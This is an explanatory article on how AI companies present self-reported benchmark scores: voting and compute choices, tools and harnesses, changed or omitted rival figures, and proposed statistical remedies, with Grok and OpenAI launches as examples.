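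Grok 3 mini looks much better when price is considered than it does in a ranking by score alone. One run at its high setting cost $0.34 on average, the same as o3-mini at low effort, but Grok 3 mini scored 81.7% on AIME 2025 and o3-mini scored 48.3%. (The averages cover slightly different sets of competitions.) For the price of one run of o3-mini-high, a customer could have bought five runs of Grok 3 mini and taken a vote. That might be the fairest comparison between the two, but it would need a cons@5 score, which xAI's chart did not have. A vote among 64 runs would have cost about $22, eleven times as much as the single run of o3-mini-high beside it in the chart.

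Prices are an imperfect guide to computation, because a company can charge less than a model costs to run. In Vals AI's tests, Grok 3 mini wrote about 16,600 tokens per problem, against 11,700 for o3-mini, but it was cheaper because xAI charged $0.50 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $4.40. These prices date from after the launch and don't cover the full Grok 3 (Think), for which xAI had announced neither a price nor a token count in February.

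Subscribers who pressed "Think" almost certainly did not get a 64-answer vote. xAI told them that the model would reason for anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes and that they could read its reasoning, which describes a single chain of thought. A vote on every question would also have multiplied xAI's computing bill for these users by about 64, and their access came with X's Premium+ subscription, which *Grok 3 Scales Up* puts at $40 a month in the United States.

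## What does the episode show about companies reporting their own scores?

A company that charts its own model chooses the metric, the number of answers per problem, how long the model may think and which tools it may use. It also chooses which rivals to show and where to get their scores. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two leading models, and a company can exploit all of them without publishing a false number. In the Grok 3 chart, the metric and the number of answers determined which model came first. In later cases, several of them at OpenAI, other choices mattered more.

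### How much computation is behind a score

OpenAI had a similar problem with FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI with OpenAI's money. The 25% that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024 was the top of a pale bar above a much shorter solid one. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and measured about 10%, close to the solid bar. OpenAI's launch page for o3-mini also gave two very different scores for o3-mini-high, about 9% without tools and more than 32% with Python. Epoch AI measured 11%.

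Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger setup for o3, given it more test-time compute, or tested it on a different selection of problems. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had tuned the released o3 for speed and everyday use, so it differed slightly from the model in the December chart. Both explanations are plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the 15-point gap. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* later reported that Grok 4 had scored 12% and 14% in two runs, ahead of every model Epoch AI had run except o4-mini, so o3 was still below 14% there.

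Meta faced a similar complaint about publishing scores for a model customers couldn't get. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) recalls that Meta denied in 2025 that it had used an internal version of Llama 4 to raise its results. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" them.

In July 2025, xAI began selling Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model on the same question at once. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) introduced it as a product of the company's work on "parallel test-time compute". The method differs from cons@64. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, Musk said that the copies choose an answer by "comparing notes" and not by majority vote. Comparing notes can select a right answer that only one copy found, if the others recognize it, and unlike a vote it also works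 for proofs.

xAI gave Heavy its own scores. Beebom's *Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Models Set New Benchmark Records* lists 100% on AIME 2025 for Heavy, and 88.9% on GPQA against 87.5% for the standard model. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gives three scores on that exam, a broad set of expert questions: 25.4% for Grok 4 alone, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% for Heavy. Tools therefore added more than twice as much as the parallel copies did.

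Customers could buy access to Grok 4 Heavy, the system whose scores xAI charted, for $300 a month, whereas xAI had never linked Grok 3's 93.3% score to any product it sold. But Heavy had no API, so outsiders again had trouble checking its scores.

Effort settings and turn limits also affect reported scores. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, says its scores are "the maximum at any effort". In one test, where models try to exploit 20 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Astra scored 39.0% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, a sevenfold lead. OpenAI disclosed a problem with Sol's score, but in footnote 14, which most readers of a results table don't reach. There, OpenAI calls the 5.5% an artifact of a 300-turn limit that real customers wouldn't face, and says Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. With that figure, Astra's lead is about 3.4-fold.

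Taking the maximum also inflates the reported score through luck. Suppose a company tests a model at five equally good settings, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. The highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average.

### Tools and harnesses

OpenAI (2025) handled this well when it introduced o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, publishing single-answer scores beside consensus@8 scores, which come from a vote among eight answers. Both models used a Python interpreter. On AIME 2025, o4-mini scored 99.5% with single answers and 100% by consensus@8, and o3 scored 98.4% and 100%. OpenAI warned readers not to compare these scores with those of models without tools, because access to a computer makes the exam easier.

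Epoch AI gives an example of how much easier tools can make a problem. One AIME 2025 problem asks how many ordered triples of positive integers up to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. Epoch AI gave it to Grok 4 without tools 100 times and got two right answers, while a Python script solves it easily. A model that is right 2% of the time has about a 73% chance of getting credit for the problem under pass@64, but almost no chance under cons@64, which scores only the most common answer.

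xAI nevertheless included Python scores for AIME in its Grok 4 charts. Epoch AI called this misleading, although xAI had paid for the evaluation. It found no fault with the AIME measurements that it could check, which were statistically indistinguishable from MathArena's. As with Grok 3 mini's solid bar, the trouble was in the presentation.

Epoch AI was also uneasy about Grok 4 Heavy's 61.9% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, because xAI had graded the proofs itself. xAI shared its best solutions to three of the problems. Epoch AI's reviewer found a false step in one and a misapplied theorem in another, which he would have marked more harshly. He added that self-grading was common and that he didn't mean to single out xAI.

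In many newer tests, models carry out tasks over many steps, so scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and passes their results back to it. OpenAI advertised 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how models cope with unfamiliar environments. Forlini reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, confirmed that score with an especially powerful harness but got 63% with its standard one.

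OpenAI's table lists Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, from its competitor Anthropic. OpenAI says its harness changes two settings to match real use and that the changes don't specifically target this test. It doesn't say which harness Opus 5 was run with. If it was the standard one, the comparison has the same flaw as xAI's Grok 3 chart. Unlike Grok 3, though, Astra would still be first without the advantage, by 63% to 30.2%.

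### Where rivals' scores come from

The Astra post is also the best-documented case of a company changing its rivals' scores. OpenAI first published it shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September 2026, took it down and then republished it. OpenAI wouldn't say why, but said the reason had nothing to do with the benchmark figures. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that several numbers had changed. The table shows some of them, with the current figures from OpenAI's page in the last column. Tier 4 is the hardest part of the FrontierMath test, and Claude Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's latest model.

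| Score | First copy, 3 September | About 5:20 p.m. | 4 September | Current page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent browser flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |

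Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6% throughout, so its lead over Fable 5.1 grew from about 10 points to 20 for part of the launch. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model, the setup and the run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform.

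That explains the smaller changes better than it explains Fable 5.1's. The FrontierMath scores look like fractions of 41 problems. If so, Fable 5.1 went from 36 right to 32, then 34, then back to 36. A new run could produce a change of that size by chance, but Forlini reports that OpenAI usually copies rivals' scores from published leaderboards, which adds no random variation. OpenAI may have switched between sources or settings, though the post doesn't explain the changes.

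Some of the changes helped rivals. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test that OpenAI ran on the Claude models itself, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. OpenAI also published comparisons that Astra lost, including Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. The episode as a whole doesn't look like a scheme to flatter Astra. Still, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune that companies rerun tests under different conditions to get higher scores. They also complained that OpenAI's system card left out the number of questions in its hallucination test.

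### Which rivals appear

xAI now has a different name. According to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), it became SpaceXAI in July 2026, in connection with its acquisition by Musk's rocket company SpaceX. In August it released Grok 4.6, which its successor, Grok 4.7, has since replaced.

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on ten measures, and Grok 4.6 came first on three. A footnote says that the rivals' scores are "the best of self-reported or publicly available results", a generous rule that gives each competitor its highest known score. SpaceXAI also showed Grok 4.6 at high effort and its rivals at their maximum. At those settings, Grok 4.6 scored 69.9% on CursorBench, a programming test, just behind Fable 5's 70.5%. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives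 70.8% at a higher setting, which would have put Grok 4.6 ahead of Fable 5.

The table's choice of rivals is more favorable to Grok 4.6. It omits Claude Opus 5, which the model card shows ahead on two of the three tests that Grok 4.6 wins in the table. Both test office work and are scored with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

| Grok 4.6's wins in the launch table | Grok 4.6 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5 (not in the launch table) |
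|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 1753 | 1741 | 1728 | 1849 |
| AA-Briefcase | 1577 | 1574 | 1502 | 1715 |
| Harvey's legal test | 15.8% | 11.3% | 2.5% | 11.7% |

With a column for Opus 5, Grok 4.6 would have had at most one win out of ten. Its lead over Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase was only three points, which on the usual Elo scale means it should win 50.4% of direct comparisons. SpaceXAI gave no reason in its post for leaving out Opus 5. The card's current revision dates from five days after the launch, but its list of changes doesn't mention adding Opus 5, so SpaceXAI probably had the scores on launch day.

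The launch table also seems to contain a copying error. It lists Fable 5 at 63.6% on the programming test FrontierCode, while the model card lists Fable 5 at 64.9% and Opus 5 at 63.6%. Grok 4.6 scored 61.3%, so its rank is the same with either figure.

OpenAI made a more visible mistake when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. In one chart of programming scores, o3's bar, labeled 69.1%, was the same height as GPT-4o's, labeled 30.8%. GPT-5's bar for its score without extended thinking, labeled 52.8%, was taller than both. Chief executive Sam Altman called it a "mega chart screwup" and said the version in the company's blog post was right. The mistake made GPT-5 look better, but it was easy to catch because the correct numbers were printed on the bars. The omission of o3-mini-high's cons@64 score from the Grok 3 chart was harder to notice because it left no visible error.

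### AIME 2025 today

Scores on AIME 2025 have risen further since GPT-5's 95.0%. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis lists GPT-5.2 at 99.0%, GPT-5 Codex at 98.7% and Gemini 3 Flash at 97.0% in its *AIME 2025 Benchmark*. Vals AI has archived its benchmark of the 2024 and 2025 exams and no longer runs it on new models. In its final results, from April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 471 of 480 answers correct (98.13%), and the next two models had 465 each.

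Majority voting raised Grok 3 (Think)'s score by 4.8 problems, but it can add at most 0.3 of a problem for a model that already averages 99%. Neither SpaceXAI's table for Grok 4.6 nor OpenAI's for Astra includes AIME.

The tests that those tables do include change quickly. SpaceXAI reported a score of 61 for Grok 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* now gives the model 31, at a higher effort setting. The score presumably fell because the index changed. OpenAI's September table used version 4.1.1, and the current version, 5.0.1, must be much harder. SpaceXAI's table didn't give a version number.

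### Proposed remedies

Epoch AI thinks outsiders should ideally grade proofs with a standard rubric, without knowing which model wrote each solution, as MathArena does. Failing that, it wants companies to publish their grading guide beforehand and the models' solutions and marks afterwards. It wrote in 2025 that no company did this.

Outside testers can still have ties to the company. xAI paid for Epoch AI's report, but Epoch AI kept control of the text and criticized xAI's charts in it. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 card lists who ran each of many tests, along with the harness and effort setting, far more detail than xAI published with Grok 3. One of those testers is Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceXAI bought for $60 billion in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. Grok 4.6 also trained on data from Cursor's users, so its CursorBench score is hardly independent.

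The card's score lists don't include error ranges. Vals AI's *Grok 4.6* reports a score of 71.82%, plus or minus 0.75 points, on Vals AI's own combined index, and lists the temperature, effort setting and answer length limit. The margins on its individual tests range from 0.42 to 5 points, so a two-point lead could be meaningful on one test but not on another.

Companies could also explain their corrections. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes to scores are normal but that companies should report what changed in the test. The list of changes in SpaceXAI's card shows that the company corrected its results on four tests by 17 August, but it doesn't give the old results.

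Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose a way to decide when a lead is real. They treat a model's chance of solving each problem as unknown and estimate it from repeated answers. If n of N answers to a problem are right, and nothing else is known about the model, the estimate is

p = (n + 1) / (N + 2).

The model's score is the average of p over all M problems. The uncertainty of that score is

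σ = (1/M) · √( Σ p(1 − p) / (N + 3) ),

where the sum runs over the problems. To compare two models, the tester divides the difference between their scores by their combined uncertainty, worked out from the two values of σ in the same way as for the gap between Grok 3 and o3-mini-high. A result of 1.645 means 95% confidence that the order is right. The paper also gives a simpler and stricter rule, which is to declare no winner when the two models' ranges overlap.

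Hariri and colleagues tried this on 11 models with up to 80 answers per problem. On HMMT, the ranking settled after an average of about 44 answers per problem, compared with about 70 for pass@k scores such as pass@8. On AIME, the pass@k rankings often never settled. The improvement over pass@1 is smaller. When every model gives the same number of answers, the method ranks them exactly as a plain average does, but it also gives the range.

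The Grok 3 dispute shows why equal numbers of answers are essential. MathArena collected four answers per problem from o3-mini-high, while xAI probably had 64 from Grok 3 (Think). The formula counts four correct answers out of four as 5/6, so it would cut o3-mini-high's score from 86.7% to 74.4%, but Grok 3's only from 77.3% to 76.5%. Grok 3 would move ahead only because it had answered more often. A fair test would need 64 answers from both models or, as the method allows, a better starting assumption than the neutral one.

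On AIME 2025, the ordinary 95% error ranges for o3-mini-high and Grok 3 mini overlap, so neither model wins under the overlap rule. Under the same rule, o3-mini-high beats Grok 3 (Think) if xAI averaged 64 runs, but not if it averaged five. xAI could have settled that comparison by publishing the number of runs.
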